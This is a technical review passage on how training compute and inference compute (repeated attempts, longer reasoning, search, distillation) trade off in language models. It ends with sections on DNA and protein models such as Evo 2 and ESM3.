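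Under both forms of the law, the optimal models were much smaller and trained on far more data than Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter implies. The table compares the best overtrained model with the Chinchilla-optimal one on five of the tasks, at equal training compute (2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs) and equal inference compute (2 × 10⁹ FLOPs per token). The inference budget, 2Nk, determines the number of attempts k for each model.

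| Task | Overtrained model | pass@k | Chinchilla-optimal model | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 37M, 27 attempts | 49.9% | 455M, 2.2 attempts | 27.3% |
| Simple reasoning | 37M, 27 attempts | 57.9% | 901M, 1.1 attempts | 18.4% |
| Simple knowledge | 84M, 12 attempts | 14.6% | 901M, 1.1 attempts | 5.8% |
| SciQ (science) | 37M, 27 attempts | 1.2% | 611M, 1.6 attempts | 0.22% |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 149M, 6.7 attempts | 0.14% | 611M, 1.6 attempts | 0.07% |

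The overtrained model also did better on the other three tasks. Scores on the science questions are so low because they measure the probability of producing the exact text of the correct answer. Guessing at random among ARC-Easy's four options would score about 25%.

The models in the comparison were trained on very different amounts of data. At this training budget, a model with 37 million parameters can train on about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. The Chinchilla-optimal models are the best ones found in practice for each task, and they don't all follow the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The 455-million-parameter model, used for LAMBADA, is close to that ratio, but the 901-million-parameter model was trained on only about five tokens per parameter. LAMBADA is therefore the fairest comparison in the table with a model trained by the usual rule, and the overtrained model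 scored nearly twice as high on it.

The advantage also remained after fine-tuning on three of the tasks, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower. This may be because overtrained models are harder to fine-tune, as earlier research had found. After standard fine-tuning on SciQ, the best overtrained model scored 56.1% and the Chinchilla-optimal one 29.0%. When fine-tuning counted only errors in the answers, the scores were 66.8% and 57.6%.

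The most serious limit on these results is that pass@k assumes a perfect verifier. For a task such as naming the capital of Egypt, checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it, so a user may be worse off with 27 guesses from a small model than with a single, more reliable guess from a larger one. The case for overtraining is therefore strongest where a program or proof checker can test each attempt.

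The models were also very small. Roberts and colleagues extended their forecasts to training budgets of 10²⁵ FLOPs, about 400,000 times the budget in the table. They plan to test the recommendations at larger scales.

Finally, the 2Nk budget leaves out attention. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate attention's compute per token at 2 × layers × width × context length, where width is the number of entries in each of the model's internal vectors. A model with 12 layers and a width of 512 has about 38 million parameters, and its attention takes as much compute as the 2N term at about 6,000 tokens of context. In a larger model, this happens at a much longer context. Long answers therefore use up a small model's compute budget faster than the formula implies.

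### Predicting pass@k from pretraining compute

The additive form of the Train-to-Test law makes a prediction that a wider range of attempts can test: the benefit of more training should not depend on k. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, measured that benefit at values of k from 1 to 10,000. They used checkpoints of eight Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. For each k they fitted

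−log pass@k = E₀(k) + C₀(k)/C^α(k)

where C is pretraining compute. If the budgets were additive on this scale, only E₀ would change with k. Instead, all three quantities changed.

| Attempts on GSM8K | Compute exponent α | Effect of ten times the pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.121 | Reducible part of −log pass@k falls by 24% |
| 10,000 | 0.375 | Reducible part of −log pass@k falls by 58% |

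On MATH, the exponent reached about 0.58 at 10,000 attempts. Krajewski and colleagues found the same kind of interaction on programming problems, where the benefit of training grew with the number of attempts. These results are good evidence that an additive law on this scale will fail over a wide enough range of attempts. An additive law could still hold on another scale, because the pass@k formula alone can produce an interaction on this one.

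The individual constants are less reliable. With one attempt, E₀ is about 2, which implies that no amount of pretraining could raise accuracy on GSM8K above about 14%. Later models have far exceeded that, so the limit must reflect the Pythia family and how the curve was fitted. Some of the rise in α may have the same cause, because E₀ falls to zero by about 100 attempts and the other two constants alone then determine the whole curve.

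Schaeffer and colleagues forecast the performance of models with more pretraining compute from models with less, and did not try to choose the best model for a sampling budget. For up to 100 attempts, their forecasts became reliable once the data included a model with at least a hundredth of the target's pretraining compute, and the relative error then levelled off at about 10%. For 10,000 attempts, the data had to include a model with about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

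Their work also measures how much overtraining hurts performance when the number of attempts is fixed. Suppose the penalties for too few parameters and too little data both shrink with an exponent of 0.5, which makes α equal to 0.25. A model with a tenth of the optimal parameters and ten times the optimal data then performs as if it had received 11% of its training compute. Under the 2Nk budget, that model also gets ten times as many attempts. Overtraining helps only if the extra attempts outweigh the loss in effective training compute.

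### Why training can make sampling more effective

Levi (2026), in *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, proposes an explanation for this interaction using a model simple enough to solve exactly. A linear model learns to predict a number from n training examples. The correct value is noisy, much more so for some questions than for others. Each attempt compares the fixed prediction with a fresh draw of the correct value and succeeds if the two are close enough. In a language model, the answers vary and the target is fixed, but Levi shows that this difference doesn't affect the exponents.

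Attempts can fail for two reasons. On very noisy questions, the correct value is spread over such a wide range that any one draw is unlikely to land near the prediction, however good the prediction is. On quieter questions, attempts fail mainly because the prediction itself is off. Training fixes only the second problem. The failure rate after many attempts falls roughly as k^(−β_eff), with

β_eff = min(β, γ(n))

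Here β depends only on how many very noisy questions there are, while γ(n) rises as training reduces the model's error. More training therefore makes each doubling of attempts more effective until γ(n) reaches β. Beyond that point, more training still lowers the failure rate, but by about the same factor for every large k, so the effects of training and sampling on the logarithm of the failure rate add together.

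From this, Levi derives a rule for dividing a budget: train until the exponent stops rising, then put more into attempts. In two small experiments, the exponent rose with training data and then levelled off, as predicted. In one, a linear classifier learned from images on which human labellers disagreed. In the other, a small language model learned GSM8K problems from a larger model's solutions, using between 10 and 6,309 examples. Levi notes that the limit β might change with a stronger model, because a question that is very uncertain for one model can be easy for another, so a developer can't assume that the exponent will level off at the same point in the next model family.

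### When reasoning steps can replace training

Attempts are only one use of inference compute. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* analyses longer reasoning in a one-layer transformer that has to work out the weights of a linear equation from examples in its prompt. In training, the model learns to estimate the weights in one step from prompts with n examples. At test time it writes k successive estimates, each correcting the last. If the test prompt is long enough, the expected squared error is at most about

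d(1 + n/(1 + H))^(−2k)

where d is the number of weights and H measures how hard the task is. H is high when the task relies on some skills that appear only faintly in the data, each skill being a direction in which the examples vary.

The formula shows exactly how training and reasoning trade off. For ten equally strong skills, H is 10, and a model trained on prompts of 30 examples reaches about the same error in two reasoning steps as a model trained on prompts of 10 examples reaches in four. More inference compute therefore reduces the training needed, measured here by the length of each training prompt. A 9.5-million-parameter version of GPT-2 showed the same tradeoff in experiments.

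The trade between training and inference compute fails when training gives too little weight to a skill that the test needs. With long training prompts, each reasoning step multiplies the squared error in a skill by roughly (1 − s/g)², where s is the skill's strength in the test and g is its strength in training. If s is 1.5 times g, each step cuts the squared error by three-quarters. If s is three times g, each step overshoots and quadruples the squared error. More reasoning does harm once s exceeds twice g.

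An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B gives limited support for this on real problems. After training on polynomial roots, the model was 1.4 percentage points worse than the original at finding greatest common divisors when its reasoning was short, and 6.4 points worse when its reasoning was long. But the long answers were mostly to harder questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning length.

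### When a poor reward or a hard task reverses the preference

*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* also analyses a linear predictor, which here draws k candidate answers. A separate linear reward model scores each candidate by its distance from the reward model's own prediction. More inference compute allows more candidates, but whether they help depends on the quality of the reward used to choose among them.

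With a perfect reward and many candidates, the squared error of the best-scoring answer is approximately

πs²·exp(Δ²/s²)/k²

where s is the spread of the candidates and Δ is the distance between their average and the truth. Doubling the number of candidates cuts the error by three-quarters. More training changes s and Δ but leaves the exponent of k at 2, so the effects of training and inference compute add on the logarithm of the error.

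If the reward is sufficiently inaccurate, error first falls as candidates are added and then rises, much as in the best-of-N model of Yano and colleagues. Once error starts to rise, extra inference compute does harm, and additional compute is better used for training. Selecting candidates in a way that doesn't always favor the top-scoring one can reduce the harm.

Even with a perfect reward, harder tasks favour training. When data are plentiful and the model starts with few assumptions about the weights, a 1% increase in candidates always cuts the error by about 2%. A 1% increase in training data cuts it by about 2x/(1 − 2x)%, where x rises with the noise in the task and falls with the square of the amount of data. The increase in candidates cuts the error more when x is below one-third. Above that, the increase in training data cuts it more, although the better choice also depends on what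 each increase costs.

Tests on GSM8K matched the predictions about rewards. When a general-purpose 7-billion-parameter model with a simple prompt judged answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the error was lowest at a limited number of candidates. With a process reward model trained on mathematics, the error fell almost steadily as the number of candidates grew.

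## Training models to reason at length

In the scaling laws above, inference compute grows with the number of separate attempts. A model can also use more inference compute within a single attempt by writing a longer chain of reasoning, and since 2024 developers have trained models to do this well. They use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. This training takes compute, but much of its effect is on how much each additional token of reasoning improves the model's performance.

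### One training step

The method needs problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or programming problems with tests. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe one step of GRPO, a widely used algorithm:

1. The model writes a group of G solutions to the same problem.
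2. A program gives each solution a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average r̄ and divides by the group's standard deviation σ. The result is the solution's advantage, (r − r̄)/(σ + ε), where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.
4. The algorithm adjusts the parameters to make solutions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

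If two of eight solutions are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The reward depends only on the final result, so any habit that makes a correct answer more likely tends to become more common, even if it makes the solution longer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1, the company's first reasoning model, learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one was failing.

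If all eight solutions are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains both correct and wrong solutions with probability 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G. For groups of eight, that is 15% when p is 0.02 but only 0.8% when p is 0.001. The model therefore learns very slowly from problems it almost never solves.

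### How training makes longer reasoning useful

Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) compares Claude Sonnet 3.6, a non-reasoning model, with Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably derived from it. When both used the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from its ability to make productive use of chains of reasoning about 30 times longer. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the total training cost of early reasoning models, while the longer answers multiplied the cost of using them.

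Wang and colleagues cut off reasoning models partway through their chains of thought and asked for an immediate answer. As the reasoning got shorter, accuracy eventually fell to the level of models without reasoning training.

The opposite test is to lengthen the reasoning of a model that has not learned to use it. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) does this with models that answer questions about sound. Longer reasoning made accuracy collapse in a model not trained to reason, and brought no clear benefit after standard reinforcement learning. After training that also rewarded good reasoning steps, accuracy rose with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for needless reasoning raised the peak to 77.1%, with reasoning chains of only 35 to 40 tokens.

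Extra inference compute harmed one version of the audio model and helped another, so the effects of training and inference compute can't be additive on any scale of accuracy. But the training rewarded different things in the two versions, so the result doesn't show that more training would have the same effect.

### The two o1 plots

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two plots of accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One varied only the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other varied only inference compute. Accuracy rose steadily in both plots, which showed compute on a logarithmic scale.

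OpenAI's results for voting come closer to a crossed experiment. The table shows the accuracy of three models on the 15 problems of the 2024 AIME, with one attempt and with a majority vote over 64 attempts. The last column uses the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the ratio of accuracy to error rate.

| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 | Gain in points | Errors removed | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
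| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 | 5% | 0.41 |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 | 22% | 0.49 |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 | 35% | 0.54 |

Voting added the most percentage points for the middle model, while o1 had the largest proportional fall in error rate. The three gains were similar in log-odds, so the effects of model and voting were nearly additive on that scale. The evidence for this pattern is weak, because there were only 15 problems and the pattern did not hold on the GPQA-Diamond science questions, where voting added 5.5 points for GPT-4o and only 0.7 for o1.

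Ord used the two plots to compare how much accuracy improves with more compute for reinforcement learning and for inference. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, Ord concludes that the same improvement takes twice as many orders of magnitude of compute. A gain that takes 100 times more inference compute would therefore take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute.

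The estimate is sensitive to small errors in reading the plots. If each hundredfold increase in compute adds exactly 33 points, a gain of 60 points would need about 4,300 times more compute.

Ord found a similar slope in a later plot, where accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning increased 10,000-fold across o1 and then o3. On another plot, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 for the same score, after roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3 on two benchmarks. This fits the rule only if OpenAI again increased reinforcement learning about tenfold, which Ord infers from the pattern.

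If more reinforcement learning always cuts the tokens needed by a constant factor, the curves of score against tokens are copies shifted sideways. Performance would then depend only on

½ log R + log I

where R is the compute for reinforcement learning and I is inference compute. As with the parallel lines in Hex, this would make the budgets additive after rescaling. Ord's rule therefore implies that they are independent in this sense among models that have already learned to reason at length, even though the first round of that training changed how much reasoning a model could use.

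Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but objects to drawing strong conclusions from these slopes. The original plots have few data points and no numbers on their compute axes, although Ord also used a later version with relative numbers. The slope also depends on the training algorithm. Epoch AI cites experiments at much smaller budgets in which an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO. OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the total cost.

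Longer chains could also flatten the training curve. If solution length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows as the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times as many steps. If accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this effect alone would halve the slope of accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute.

Ord also estimates that matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining, roughly the gap between successive GPT generations, would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning. This assumes that a hundredfold increase in pretraining is worth 1,000 times more inference compute. At the Hex rate of 15 for each factor of ten, it would be worth 225 times more, which would reduce the estimate to about 50,000-fold. Either increase would be extremely expensive for a developer that already uses as much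 compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, because even a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from that point raises total training compute 5.5 times.

### Lower coverage after training

Reinforcement learning can also make repeated sampling less useful. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after this training. It tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, and related models on programming and visual problems. Both versions of each model got the same prompts, without worked examples.

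The trained models did better than the original models with one attempt, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the original 32-billion-parameter model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts.

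Yue and colleagues also found that training increased both the number of problems a model solved nearly every time and the number it never solved. A hypothetical benchmark with an easier and a harder half shows how this can reverse the ranking.

| | Success rate, easier half | Success rate, harder half | Average, 1 attempt | Average pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 96% |
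| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40% | 56% |

With a reversal like this, the effects cannot be additive on any scale. The interaction is also the opposite of the one in pretraining, where Krajewski and Schaeffer found that better-trained models gained more from extra attempts. How training and inference compute interact therefore depends on the stage of training.

Lucky guesses could account for some of the original models' advantage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the correct one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that the models rarely solved, and found that the original model had produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of them. The original models also had an advantage on programming problems, where guessing rarely passes all the tests.

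One cause is that training concentrates a model's probability on fewer continuations, so repeated attempts become more alike and extra samples help less. Yue and colleagues made sampling more random until the trained model's outputs were as varied as the original's. This improved pass@k slightly, but the original model still did better, so lower variety explains only part of the gap. Using 32 solutions per problem in training instead of 8 also helped only slightly.

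Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use reasoning it is already capable of, without adding fundamentally new abilities. On AIME, the original model could solve almost all the problems that the trained model could. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, although that test used only two problems. Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, raised pass@k at every number of attempts.

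Cai and colleagues found a similar limit in five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 on three mathematics benchmarks by only 0.5 percentage points, while their method raised it by 9.8 points over the original models. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 attempts per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solved, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO. The teacher's solutions help the model produce some correct solutions, which GRPO can then reinforce.

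This only partly answers Yue and colleagues, because the new reasoning came from a teacher. Cai and colleagues also cite studies in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve without a teacher. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning has made models capable of long tasks that they could not have completed before with any amount of inference compute. Yue and colleagues leave open whether models trained at larger scale could overtake the original models at high k.

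A user who takes the first answer is still better off with the trained model, since extra coverage helps only with a good verifier.

### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) introduces tasks on which longer reasoning made reasoning models less accurate. In one task, the prompt mentions two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probability statements, and asks how many fruits there are, to which the answer is always two.

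The study varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled test, models were asked to use a particular reasoning budget. In the natural test, models answered each question five times with no mention of a budget, and the shorter answers were compared with the longer ones.

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with little reasoning to 85–90% with long reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% in the natural test when the prompt contained five distractions, but showed no similar drop in the controlled test. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, though it also tended to write shorter reasoning. In their reasoning, models repeatedly returned to the irrelevant details and tried to use everything in the prompt.

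The controlled results are better evidence than the natural test that longer reasoning causes errors. In the natural test, a model may write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. This could also explain Wang and colleagues' finding that reasoning models' shorter answers to the hardest MATH problems were more often correct.

The effect differed by model and task. In the controlled test with pieces of Python code as distractions, longer reasoning lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy to about 80% but raised o3's. When predicting grades, some models relied on misleading features of the data after longer reasoning, and a few worked examples largely corrected this. Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks stayed high.

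Gema and colleagues also tested older tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning did little harm on these tasks, which suggests that increasing model size and increasing reasoning length can cause different kinds of failure.

### Turning inference results into training data

A developer can train a model on the results of compute-heavy inference so that the model needs less compute when it is used. Ord's essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system. As in the Hex experiment, a tree search used the network to find better moves than the network suggested on its own. After 25,000 games played this way, DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves chosen by the search and the results of the games. The improved network could play better without search and made the next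 round of search stronger.

Language-model developers can generate many solutions, keep those that pass a check, and train a new model on them. Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. The check matters because the new model can learn the errors in its training data. Ord suggests that for essays and other work without a definite answer, models could use extra inference compute to edit and assess many drafts, but selecting the best draft is less reliable than checking a definite answer.

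Suppose a model solves problems 2% of the time, so it needs 50 attempts on average to solve one. Generating one correct solution to each of 10,000 problems then takes about 500,000 attempts. Training once on those solutions, at three times the compute per token, adds the equivalent of 30,000 more. If the model then succeeds 50% of the time on similar problems, it needs only two attempts on average, which saves 48 per question. After about 11,000 questions, the compute saved equals the compute used to generate the solutions and train on them.

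Niu and colleagues classify saved results as part of training when they improve a model only through later fine-tuning or distillation. By that rule, the 500,000 attempts count toward training compute, although the model generated them the same way it generates answers for users. Reinforcement learning also includes inference, which makes up a quarter of the compute in a simple version that trains once on every token it generates. A student model's training total can leave out the large amount of compute used to produce its teacher's solutions.

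### Comparing current models

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), the evaluator METR measures progress by the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled human would need. METR found that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on mainly software tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, it reaches up to 27 hours for public models. The trend compares successive models, so it reflects the combined effect of changes in training compute, inference compute and algorithms.

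The inference compute needed for a fixed score also changes quickly. Epoch AI reports that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took o4-mini 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and GPT-5.2 about 5 million in December 2025. The cost fell only about threefold because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive. This comparison uses one point from each model's curve of score against tokens, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training compute.

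In December 2026, Anthropic published data that help separate pretraining from later training. Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. The table, based on oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compares this loss with AECI, an index of general capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
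|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

With almost the same pretraining loss, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. It also beat GPT-4.5, which had a lower loss. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Training after pretraining and longer reasoning can therefore raise capability substantially without a better pretrained model, but we can't tell from these scores how much each contributed.

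The effect of training compute is even harder to isolate across released models, because developers keep improving their algorithms. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, though compute remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOPs in training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish considers compute a less accurate guide to frontier progress than outsiders expect.

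Estimates of algorithmic progress vary too much to support a simple correction for it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly fall for capabilities that earlier models had already reached. Suppose a new model has ten times the training compute of one released a year earlier. Measured in orders of magnitude, better algorithms would account for 44% of the combined increase from compute and algorithms at Epoch AI's rate, but 64% at the 60-fold rate.

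Each company measures pretraining loss with its own code, so according to oaoage, only the slopes of their curves are comparable, not the values. Changing an evaluation's format can also change the measured loss, even when compute stays the same.

OpenAI's results from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, show how much submission rules can affect a model's score. A version of o1 with extra programming training scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, chosen using tests and a learned score. Choosing the 50 at random would have scored 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection method, the model scored 362. This increase reflects both more attempts and a looser rule that lets the contest's grader find the correct program.

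## DNA and protein sequence models

DNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and T, and a protein is a chain of 20 kinds of amino acid, so researchers can train models on these sequences much as they train models on text. Repeated sampling and search also work as they do for language, but checking the results is harder. Only a laboratory experiment can show whether a new protein folds or works as intended, whereas a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem. Experiments are slow and expensive, so most studies rely on another model's predictions instead.

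### Training on nucleotides and amino acids

Two training tasks are common. A causal model predicts each nucleotide or amino acid from the ones before it, as most language models do with tokens. A masked model predicts hidden positions from the sequence on both sides.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained over 300 protein models with 3.5 million to 10.7 billion parameters. They found that with ten times the training compute, the best causal model is about 4 times as large and uses 3 times as much data, while the best masked model is about 6 times as large and uses 1.7 times as much data. Chinchilla's equal split would multiply both model size and data by about 3.2. The paper's fitted curves imply that ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 6% for causal models and 7.5% for masked ones.

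The supply of data can also limit training. A masked model with 3 billion parameters overfitted when trained for 13 passes over a standard dataset of 15 billion amino acids. Cheng and colleagues largely solved this by adding proteins found in environmental samples, which brought the total to 194 billion amino acids.

Shah, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *dnaHNet* that the best amount of DNA training data depends on the architecture. Their model learns to group nucleotides into chunks of about six, so its main network has fewer items to process. With 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the best version trained on 140 billion nucleotides, while the best model with StripedHyena 2, an architecture that reads nucleotides one at a time, trained on 68 billion. If the 6ND formula holds for StripedHyena 2, that model had about 200 million parameters and trained on about 350 nucleotides per parameter. This is far above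 Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, but a nucleotide carries at most two bits of information, much less than a typical word fragment can.

### Designing accessible DNA with Evo 2

Cells pack their DNA around proteins, and the combination is called chromatin. The machinery that reads genes can reach the DNA only where the packing is open, so the pattern of open and closed regions helps determine which genes are active. In the February 2025 preprint *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues used search to write DNA with a chosen pattern. Evo 2 is a causal model built on StripedHyena 2. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion nucleotides.

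Evo 2 can't take an accessibility pattern as an instruction, so two other kinds of model, Enformer and Borzoi, guide it. Both predict accessibility from a DNA sequence. The search repeats three steps:

1. Evo 2 writes many possible continuations of the sequence so far, each 128 nucleotides long.
2. Enformer and four Borzoi models predict the accessibility pattern that each continuation would produce, and the system scores how well it matches the target.
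3. Beam search keeps the best continuations and extends them.

Brixi and colleagues measured design quality by AUROC, the probability that a random position meant to be open has higher predicted accessibility than a random position meant to be closed. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect design gives 1. Sampling 30 or more continuations at each step and keeping the best two gave an AUROC of about 0.9.

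Each doubling of the search budget raised quality, measured by AUROC, by roughly the same amount, though this pattern must end as AUROC approaches 1. The budget is the number of nucleotides sampled per nucleotide of the finished design. Ordinary generation samples one, while the searches that reached an AUROC of 0.9 sampled at least 30. The budget excludes the compute that Enformer and Borzoi use to score every candidate.

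The curve covers different search budgets and target patterns but not different amounts of training, so it doesn't come from a crossed experiment. Repeating the searches with the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2, which was trained with about a twenty-fourth as much compute, would make a small crossed experiment that varies both training and search compute.

As a control, Brixi and colleagues replaced Evo 2 with a source of random nucleotides. Design quality then improved less for the same number of nucleotides sampled. The designs contained unnatural combinations of neighbouring nucleotides, and the predictions of the Enformer and Borzoi models differed more for these designs. The researchers suspect that some of the sequences scored well because of errors in the predictors. Pretraining therefore seems to make search more useful, partly by keeping candidates close to natural DNA, where the predictors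 are more reliable. But the experiment only compared a trained model with an untrained source, so it doesn't show how the benefit changes as training compute grows.

In the preprint, the models that guided the search also scored its results, so their errors could have inflated the scores. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version in *Nature*, reports experiments that validated the designed patterns. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a post from the research institute that led the project, gives the measurements. The designs spelled "ARC" and "EVO2" in Morse code, with narrow open regions for dots and wide ones for dashes. Researchers at the University of Washington synthesised the DNA and inserted it into mouse embryonic stem cells. The measured accessibility matched the predictions with AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.95.

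The predictors were therefore reliable for these designs, although the measurements don't show how real accessibility changes with the search budget. Arc Institute had less success with a harder task, designing DNA that should be more accessible in one human cell line than in another. Only 4 of 24 designs produced more than a twofold difference.

### Searching for rare protein designs with ESM3

ESM3 is a protein model that generates a sequence by starting with hidden positions and filling in some of them at each step. It can also predict the folded structure. In *Scaling Test Time Inference for Protein Language Models*, a web report from the research organisation Biohub, Jung tested search with the open version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters.

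The task was to design a protein around a few given amino acids that hold a small molecule in place. A design succeeded if its pTM, the model's confidence in the overall fold, was above 0.8 and its rMSD, the deviation of the predicted structure from the target, was below 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres).

Jung estimated a success rate of 0.0571% from two successes in 3,500 independent samples. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.007% to 0.2%. The best-of-8 figure, a 0.456% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, was calculated from the single-sample rate using the pass@k formula rather than measured separately.

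Beam search can do better if the quality of a partly finished sequence predicts the quality of the final one. Jung found a strong correlation between the two, and used it to discard weak candidates early. For the first four of the eight steps, the system generated sequences independently. It then scored the candidates, kept the best and continued each one in four ways. The search looked for the lowest value of

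e^(−5(p − 0.8)) + e^(0.5(r − 2))

where p is pTM and r is rMSD. A design exactly on both thresholds scores 2, and the penalty rises quickly when either measure is much worse.

Beam search had a much higher success rate than best-of-N, even when best-of-N used about ten times as many samples. Jung also set a harder target, an rMSD below 1.5 ångströms. None of the 3,500 plain samples reached it, but beam search did with both 176 and 352 model runs per search. Jung estimated each beam-search success rate from only 60 generations. A single success in 60 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.04% to 9%, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

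The 3,500 plain samples took 28,000 model runs, while 60 beam searches of 176 runs each took about 10,600, so beam search didn't do better by generating more sequences. However, these counts leave out structure prediction. Jung folded each plain sample 16 times, using 32 steps each time, which adds 512 runs to the eight that generated the sequence. Beam search also has to score partly finished sequences, so its total compute could be much higher than these counts.

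The experiment used only one model size, so it can't show how model size and inference compute interact. ESM3 generated the designs and made the predictions used to judge their success, and the designs were not tested in a laboratory.

Another of Jung's experiments shows that extra compute does not always help. For proteins of 256 amino acids, filling in the sequence over more steps did not improve results when ESM3 first filled the positions where its predictions were least uncertain overall, but it did when ESM3 first filled the positions where the most probable amino acid had the largest lead over the second most probable. For proteins of 64 or 128 amino acids, the first ordering worked well with only eight steps.

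### Tree search and evolutionary search

*ProtInvTree* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) applied tree search to the same ESM3 model for inverse folding, the task of finding a sequence that folds into a given structure. Many different sequences can fold into nearly the same structure, so the search has many possible solutions to explore.

Each node of the tree is a partly filled sequence. The search chooses a node by balancing high scores against branches it has rarely tried, and ESM3 fills in more positions in several different ways. To score a new node quickly, the system fills in all its remaining positions in one step. ESMFold, a structure-prediction model, then predicts the shape of the completed sequence, and the score is how closely that shape matches the target. The search uses this score to update the nodes above and repeats the process up to 50 times.

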